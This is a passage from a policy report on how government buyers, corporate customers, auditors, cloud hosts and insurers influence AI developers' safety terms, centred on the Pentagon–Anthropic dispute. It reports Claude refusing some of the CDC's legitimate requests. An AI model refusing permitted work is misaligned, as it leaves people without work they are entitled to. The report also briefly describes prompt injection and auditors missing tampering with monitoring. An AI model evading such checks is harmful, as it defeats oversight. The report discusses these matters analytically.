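Scarce computing capacity also helps the developer, because a developer with more demand than it can serve can sell a departing buyer's share to someone else. If it loses $1 million in profit from the hospital group but gains $900,000 in profit from a customer on the waiting list, it is only $100,000 worse off.

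Switching is also expensive for the buyer, which may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and repeat security checks. The new model may be worse at some tasks. Switching tends to get harder as a buyer builds more of its work around one model, so it usually has the most power before it signs the first contract.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is an unusually well-documented case of a large buyer trying to change a developer's terms. The Pentagon wanted fewer safety limits rather than more, but the dispute still tests how much power a large buyer has over a developer.

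Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

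These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a copy once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

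Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors to choose from. Anthropic had until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that the military needed it.

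Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

### The effect on contractors

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In an earlier ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that this would bar a company that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot from being a defence contractor.

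The formal designation of 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying national security systems directly or as a subcontractor. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and applied the ban to defence contractors' work for the department. Government lawyers later told the district court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

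Many contractors had already started looking for ways to end their ties with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the risks of being associated with it. One partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model, although that agency has nothing to do with the military. Customers like these may care less about the precise legal scope of a ban than about displeasing a government they depend on.

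The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it found Claude hard to give up. Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

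### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had based the designation on two statutes. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, Anthropic could challenge one in a district court but had to take the other directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. CCIA joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source.

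| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one (No. 26-1049) |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Main risk the statute describes | An "adversary" may sabotage "or otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
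| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes |
| Free speech and due process claims | Anthropic won both | Anthropic lost both |
| Practical effect | Blocks this designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond. In Lin's reading, § 3252 concerns covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". The department had also skipped legally required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the rules assign it to the department's intelligence chief. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had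 considered a less drastic measure.

The government's technical argument changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach an installed model, the government argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

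Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also left the department free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" broadly to include skilfully controlling something, even without a bad motive. The court could therefore consider what Anthropic might do to Claude without examining its motive. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority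 also thought courts owed the department more deference on national security.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the Act did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She wrote that Congress had meant to stop deceptive acts of subversion. Under the majority's definition, she warned, any contractor willing to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk.

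The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about how far to trust the government's account. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the petition as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three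 major cases since 2018.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $17 billion, up about 47% from the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue had grown by about 144%. These growth rates imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and about $4.7 billion in the first, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

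Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of first-quarter revenue | Share of third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Pentagon contract, at its maximum value | $200 million | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| One quarter's share of that contract | $25 million | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| The lowest reading of "multiple billions" | $2 billion | 42% | 12% |

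Anthropic's two-year contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, while the company feared losing at least $2 billion in revenue in 2026. On these figures, about 95% of the threatened loss came from other customers. Anthropic had a reason to give the court a high estimate, and revenue is only a rough substitute for profit. But even if the true loss were a quarter of what it feared, customers following the Pentagon's lead would still have accounted for about 80% of it.

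Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, so these clients must have been worth far more to it than the Pentagon's own contract. A developer that earned most of its money from consumer subscriptions would have had fewer customers whom the Pentagon could order to leave.

Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had already threatened the wider ban. It may have valued the two limits very highly, since it told the department that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it. It may also have expected a court to intervene, which would have lowered *p*. Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth's post.

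The D.C. Circuit did not suspend the other designation. In April it described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore remained shut out of Pentagon work, but its revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so it could evidently afford to lose the Pentagon's business. Whether it could have afforded the wider ban is unknown, because the injunction kept that ban from taking effect.

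Ordinary bargaining achieved more than the threats did. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, presumably because it lost little by doing so, but it did not give up the last two in response to the threats.

### A military's needs and a supplier's limits

The Pentagon had good reasons to want a model without special conditions. A commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do, and the meaning of "mass surveillance" or "autonomous warfare" could be disputed in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. That would be a poor arrangement in a war. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the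 America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

Models can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith. But an army could not easily tolerate such a failure during battle.

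Anthropic had good reasons too. A developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and it may reasonably decline to sell the model for uses where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic was not trying to stop the military from buying a different product. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

The military's need for dependable tools therefore justifies buying from someone else. It may also justify keeping Claude out of products that contractors build for the department, because the department would depend on those too. It does not explain why Hegseth's order should also cover a contractor's customer-service chatbot, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised that part of the order.

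### Buying power serves the buyer

Lin considered the wider measures a use of the government's sovereign power, not its power as a customer. An ordinary buyer can take its money elsewhere and set terms for the work its suppliers do for it, but it cannot ban a developer from every federal agency or publicly label the developer a threat to national security. A hospital group or a bank could therefore do less than the Pentagon's example suggests, even if it spent just as much.

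A buyer with this much power will use it for its own purposes, which may conflict with a developer's safety limits. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude in ways that its developer considered unsafe, and GSA similarly sought permission for "any lawful Government purpose" in its March draft clause. The size of the budget doesn't determine what a buyer demands, so another administration could use the same purchasing power to require stricter testing.

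The dispute may also influence other developers. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A smaller developer that got most of its revenue from defence contractors might well give up a safety limit before anyone threatened it.

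Anthropic could hold out partly because nearly all its revenue came from elsewhere. That would also make it easier to refuse a public buyer that wanted more safety testing.

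## Can corporate customers and platforms enforce safety terms?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers, many of them companies. If those companies all demanded the same safety terms, a developer would find them much harder to refuse than any one government department. But companies buy separately, and each must first work out whether a product is safe.

### A bank buys an AI agent

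Suppose a bank wants an AI agent, a program that can act on its own, to settle disputed card payments. A software vendor builds the agent on a frontier developer's model, which the vendor rents through a cloud host. The bank starts by sending the vendor a questionnaire.

| The bank might ask | Concern | Who mainly suffers if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone train a model on our customers' data? | Privacy | The bank and its customers |
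| Can a hidden instruction in an email make the agent pay out money? | Security | The bank |
| What does each settled dispute cost? | Price | The bank |
| How often does the agent reject a valid claim? | Safety of the bank's customers | The customers, then the bank if they complain or leave |
| Could the underlying model help someone plan a chemical attack? | Public safety | People with no connection to the bank |

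The bank has a strong reason to ask the first three questions, some reason to ask the fourth and very little to ask the last. AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents, has a similar emphasis. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists its six areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most of the controls protect the buyer or the agent's users, for example from leaked data or invented answers. The "society" controls mainly protect people other than the buyer and users, and cover cyberattacks and threats to national security.

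Vendors often provide very little when buyers ask about safety. The consultancy RockCyber says in *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* that a typical reply contains a policy document, a description of the model and a line such as "we take AI safety seriously". It advises buyers to ask for evidence from someone outside the team that built the product.

The bank can enforce the vendor's answer more easily if the contract repeats it. The bank might negotiate for the right to test and suspend the agent, and for notice before the vendor changes the underlying model. It could also use a flow-down clause to require the vendor to get the same notice from the developer.

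After that, somebody has to monitor the agent. Pratt, in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, reports that customers request monitoring after deployment less than any other service from assurance providers. A bank that skips it will also be in a weak position at renewal, because it won't have a record of wrong refunds and rejected claims to support a demand for better terms.

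Businesses largely buy AI without human-rights due diligence, meaning checks for harms such as biased decisions or exploitative surveillance of workers, according to a United Nations working group quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*.

### What buyers accept as proof

A vendor can offer several kinds of evidence, and they prove quite different things.

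| Evidence | What somebody inspects | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages AI, including its policies and processes | Whether a particular product behaves safely |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent's controls and its responses to simulated attacks | Whether that agent is set up like the one the buyer will use |
| System card | The developer's own tests of its model | Whether the developer tested well and reported the bad results |
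| Outside evaluation | Usually a model's dangerous capabilities | How the developer makes safety decisions, and how later versions behave |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. DQS's *ISO 42001 explained* describes a two-stage audit by an accredited body, followed by periodic checks. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard focuses on organisations, while the EU AI Act focuses on individual systems. The bank's vendor could therefore have an excellent procedure for recording wrongly rejected claims and still sell an agent that rejects too many valid claims.

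AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), examines the agent itself. In Sigman's account, the company first looks for gaps in a vendor's controls and helps close them. It then attacks the agent with techniques such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, and Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says AIUC repeats the behavioural tests every quarter. Sigman works for Schellman, so he has an interest in the standard's success.

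Zeltser is more critical in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify, including which tools and data the test covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Most seriously, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that their company would lose money on claims if it certified bad agents. That gives the company a reason to catch failures that lead to claims, but not harms the insurance doesn't cover.

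Zeltser also warns that some of the safety and society controls call for judgment, so a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. The areas that matter most to people outside the contract can therefore have the weakest proof. For the bank, Zeltser's most useful advice is to check which model version, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly result. If the vendor changed models the day after a test, nearly three months could pass before the next test.

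Developers write their own system cards, and they have the most information and the most to lose from a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* found at the end of 2025 that the cards often left out test methods and sometimes didn't name the outside evaluators. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence what they published. A bank that reads a favourable evaluation therefore may not know whether another evaluation was unfavourable.

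### Four levels of audit

The four grades of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which it calls AI Assurance Levels, are meant to make such results easier to interpret.

| Level and duration | Access | What examiners could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including its written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
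| 2, moderate: several months or more | Some access to model internals; training and test logs; the full safety argument; staff in several departments | Secret training runs; problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high: several years | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high: continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

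Examiners have to take less on trust at higher levels. At level 1 they largely accept what the company tells them, while at level 2 they rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one on sale.

The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. It describes some existing reviews, including METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, as among the first at level 1. Its cost figures are very uncertain. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, and would gain if more companies bought audits.

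A recurring concern in the paper is the "abstraction error", in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Examiners might find a developer's flagship model well controlled and never see a riskier version built for a particular customer. Small changes in setup can lead to the same error. Suppose the model in the bank's agent passed a level 2 audit as a chatbot. The agent can pay refunds and read customers' emails, so the audit provides little evidence about whether a fraudster could trick it. The bank needs a test of its own agent as well as the developer's audit.

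The paper proposes that audit conclusions expire automatically when a major change undermines them, and that someone other than the developer be required to pay for level 3 audits. Outside payment would remove the conflict of interest that Zeltser finds in certification today, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to volunteer to pay.

### Regulators that make banks check their suppliers

A bank has stronger reasons to demand evidence from a technology supplier when its own regulator can ask to see it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires a bank's contracts for important functions to include the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and it requires the bank to have a plan for leaving the supplier. A vendor that wants European banks as customers has to accept terms it might refuse to give a retailer of the same size.

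Under DORA, every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, and regulators also use these registers to identify suppliers that need direct supervision. On 18 November 2025, the three EU financial authorities named 19 critical suppliers chosen using the registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), but not specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

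The supervisors can inspect a critical supplier's premises and require regular reports. If the supplier ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of it. Authorities would then be enforcing the rules through the supplier's customers, and an order to every bank in a country would threaten a supplier far more than one bank's complaint. But PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers* puts the supervisory staff at about 30, or fewer than two per supplier. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

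DORA's purpose is to keep financial services running and secure. An agent that is always available and resists hackers could satisfy that purpose even if its underlying model would help a stranger make a weapon.

US policy has been less consistent. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty quantitative model. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says the new guidance covers vendors' products and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The bank in the example therefore could not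 tell its vendor that this guidance required any test of the agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must work out much of the problem themselves.

In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that AI had nonetheless become a subject of routine bank examinations. In September, an association of state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though the largest banks have national charters. The OCC (2026) has also produced a framework for its own examiners. It applies to what the agency calls "super intelligence", including agents that decide on credit or detect fraud, and has sections on testing, monitoring and vendor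 risk.

These questions can change a purchase without creating a new legal duty. A bank that expects an examiner to ask how it tested an agent will want documentation from the vendor, though it may settle for whatever takes the least effort to produce. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to go further, after federal agencies had left agents out of the guidance they issued that year. By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited by Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

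Regulated industries seem to be more demanding customers. According to BCS's *What is AI assurance?*, financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals lead in AI assurance, partly because they already have a culture of outside audits.

### Cloud hosts and app stores

A platform can refuse a product to thousands of customers at once. When the bank's vendor rents a model through a cloud host, it usually has to accept the host's acceptable-use rules as well as the developer's. If the bank then puts the agent in its mobile app, Apple's and Google's app store rules apply too. A use must satisfy all of these rules, and any of these companies can cut it off.

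App stores mostly regulate apps rather than the AI models behind them. In 2024 Google Play began requiring apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. In November 2025 Apple began requiring apps to get permission before they share personal data with another company's AI. Both rules are useful to consumers, but neither requires testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

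Removing an app from a store also doesn't stop all use of it. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy regulator. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still reach the chatbot through a web browser. A cloud host has more control because the model runs on its computers. If the host closes the vendor's account, the agent stops working everywhere. Hosts are therefore slow to close a large customer's account, because the customer's business could fail or its patients could lose a service.

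In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examines what hosts could do while a model is running and reviews earlier proposals that computing providers should identify their customers, keep records and enforce rules. These measures are fairly simple to apply to a large training run, because a few identifiable customers rent many chips for a long time. But a host serving a finished model may receive millions of small requests, many from other software, and closer monitoring would intrude on users' privacy.

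Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial production. For those ratings, Ansari assumed a cooperative host and users of low or medium skill. A host might misreport which model it is running, and Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a host with the resources of a state. Someone who retrains a model can remove its built-in safeguards, although the host's outer controls, such as account checks, may survive.

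Strict cloud rules might also push the riskiest users towards downloadable models, which they can run without a host. The largest hosts have mixed motives, since they earn money from usage, and Google and Microsoft also sell their own models. A host has a clear interest in removing a product that brings lawsuits or bad publicity, but much less interest in guarding against a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

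### Will customers pay for safety?

In Tsoy's economic model, customers pay more for a safer AI model because it saves them the cost of accidents. They will do this only if they can tell which models are safer. Suppose a bank would pay $100,000 a year more for a safe agent, half of vendors sell safe agents, and making an agent safe costs $60,000 a year. If the bank can't tell which agents are safe, it will offer any vendor only $50,000 extra. A careful vendor then loses $10,000 on its safety work, while a careless one keeps the $50,000. Careful vendors cut back on safety, which gives the bank even less reason to pay extra.

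*Frontier AI Auditing* calls this adverse selection and expects audits to help. With a reliable certificate that costs $20,000 a year, the careful vendor could charge the full $100,000 and come out $20,000 ahead. But if a careless vendor can get the same certificate by choosing a narrow test and a lenient auditor, the certificate only makes both agents more expensive.

The available evidence suggests that few customers ask for outside proof. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, from a nonprofit with members in industry and civil society, finds that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value. Pratt, writing for the same organisation, reports that 52% of attendees at a workshop in Glasgow named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in the field. When 76 of them chose promising ways to raise demand, legislation came first with 46%. The attendees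 were already interested in assurance, so the poll is a poor guide to ordinary buyers' views. But in DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI*, a report by UK regulators, many assurance providers also looked to regulators to create more demand, even though sellers have good reason to exaggerate it.

Several explanations for weak demand apply to the bank's purchase. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists benefits to others and coordination failures among the main barriers. If the bank pays to have a model audited, its competitors can use the same model without sharing the cost, so each bank has a reason to wait for another to pay. Wahl's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026) adds that many buyers don't know assurance services exist and that developers worry about exposing their secrets. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

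Some vendors respond to buyers. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that in August 2026 Cursor, an AI coding tool, added AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and a security certificate to a page that had listed only a general report on its controls. That suggests Cursor thought certificates would help it sell, but it doesn't show that any customer paid more or chose Cursor because of them. The certificates may have mattered mainly to customers worried about their own code. A better test would compare the prices and sales of similar products before and after one of them passed a demanding safety audit.

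The fee for an audit should not be much of an obstacle for a leading developer. A $1 million audit would cost about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Suppose ten banks each bring a developer $500,000 a year in profit, and the developer sees a one-in-four chance that all ten will leave if it refuses an audit. Its expected loss from refusing is $1.25 million a year, which is more than the fee. The developer might still refuse because of what an auditor could see or publish.

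*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that markets alone probably won't create enough demand for audits. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling to companies or even releasing products. Others may gain in the short term by cutting corners. The paper therefore also discusses a legal mandate, which would apply to developers that corporate customers cannot influence.

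## Do insurers make AI safer, or withdraw from the risk?

Liability insurance can give someone in the market a financial interest in protecting third parties. A bank that buys an AI agent has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone plan a chemical attack, but an insurer that covers the developer against lawsuits may have to pay the victims. However, the insurer pays only if the developer is legally responsible and the policy doesn't exclude the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's comments in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. In 2026, many insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from their standard policies.

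### How an insurer can change a company's conduct

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $40 million, perhaps because its model writes faulty code for customers. Spending $1 million on extra testing would halve the chance. Without insurance, the testing saves the developer an expected $2 million a year, so it is worth doing. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a flat premium, the developer saves nothing by testing and may stop, a problem known as moral hazard.

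The insurer can restore the incentive by combining a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, with a lower premium for developers that test. With a $10 million deductible alone, testing would save the developer $0.5 million, which is less than the testing costs. If the insurer also charges $1.5 million rather than $3 million to cover the other $30 million when the developer tests, the total saving is $2 million again.

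That discount works only if the insurer can tell which developers have done the testing. The insurer can send inspectors, make testing a condition of cover and refuse claims from developers that skipped it, or decline to insure a developer at all.

Insurers can also pay for safety research that no single customer would fund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, gives the example of car insurers, who set up an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Three insurers with 80% of a market could agree to fund such an institute much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Trout works for AIUC, the insurance startup behind the AIUC-1 standard, but the company did not fund the paper.

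### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A developer has less reason to pay for safety when an accident could cause more harm than its assets can cover. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and $300 million a year of safety work would cut that chance to 0.5%. The work would save society an expected $500 million a year, so it is worth doing. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion, which makes it judgment-proof for the other $90 billion. The work would save it an expected $50 million a year, less than the work costs, so it declines.

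Full insurance, priced to the risk, would solve this. The fair premium on a $100 billion policy would be $1 billion a year, falling to $500 million if the developer did the safety work. Spending $300 million on that work would then save the developer $500 million in premiums. But somebody would have to require the policy, because no developer would choose to buy it when going uninsured costs an expected $100 million a year.

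Smaller policies do much less. The table below assumes that victims always win, that premiums equal the insurer's expected payments, and that the developer also loses its own assets if the policy does not cover all the harm.

| Cover | Saving on the premium | Saving on the developer's own expected loss | Total | Does $300 million of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50 million | $50 million | No |
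| $50 million | $0.25 million | $50 million | $50.25 million | No |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | No |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million | No |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $50 million | $300 million | It breaks even |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $0 | $500 million | Yes |

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is less than the amounts in the last two rows. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers a disaster that kills a million people, which would exhaust any plausible policy and bankrupt the developer. It proposes punitive damages as another way to deter such a disaster.

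An insurer could also make the safety work a condition of cover. But an insurer with $2 billion at stake would expect the work to save it only $10 million, and might not risk losing a customer by insisting. It would be more likely to insist on an equally effective measure that cost $5 million.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory insurance helps. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that judgment-proof companies take too little care. One of them, Boomhower's 2019 study of oil drilling, found that an insurance mandate improved outcomes. However, insurers can cover damage from an oil well much more fully than damage from a $100 billion catastrophe.

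### Permission to exclude AI

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think tank report from September 2026, describes insurers preparing to withdraw. More than 60 groups of insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed AI exclusions with state insurance commissioners, who regulate policy wording. By April, commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to The Information. Most filings used templates from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language. The templates became available in January, and in July the office's parent company confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

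Some AI exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Suppose a patient sues a hospital over a wrong prescription, and the complaint blames the AI tool that took the doctor's dictation. Under this exclusion, the hospital could lose cover for the claim even if the tool worked correctly and a nurse misread the note.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Most corporate policies currently don't mention AI, so they may cover AI risks that the insurer hasn't priced, which the industry calls silent cover. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents under silent cover.

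CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 AI hazards and eight kinds of insurance, which marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. CSIS says the chart shows insurers retreating, but the chart is based on a broker's work from 2023, before the retreat. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted it from that work. Many of the gaps also mean only that a company needs a different policy. For example, a company whose general liability insurance covers physical injuries needs cyber insurance to cover stolen data.

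CSIS says that an activity nobody will insure is effectively prohibited for many businesses, but this is true only where someone requires the business to have insurance. Otherwise, a hospital whose insurer excludes an AI tool can keep using it and bear the risk itself. That might make the hospital more careful, since no insurer would pay for its mistakes. It would also lose little supervision, since a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI. Injured patients are the most likely to suffer from an exclusion, if the hospital can't pay them.

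The CSIS report recommends licensing organisations to verify AI systems. Its sponsor, Fathom, is a nonprofit that promotes this approach. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop. CSIS accepts that recent insurance products partly support their argument.

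### What specialist insurers offer

CSIS and Jia and colleagues describe several products designed for AI.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level | Its experts assess the model first |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers and breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | AI agents certified against AIUC-1 | Up to $50 million |
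| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringed usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for a company's own models, so a business that uses ChatGPT has no cover |
| PICC (China) | Infringement of copyright, portrait rights or reputation by AI content | A pilot scheme |

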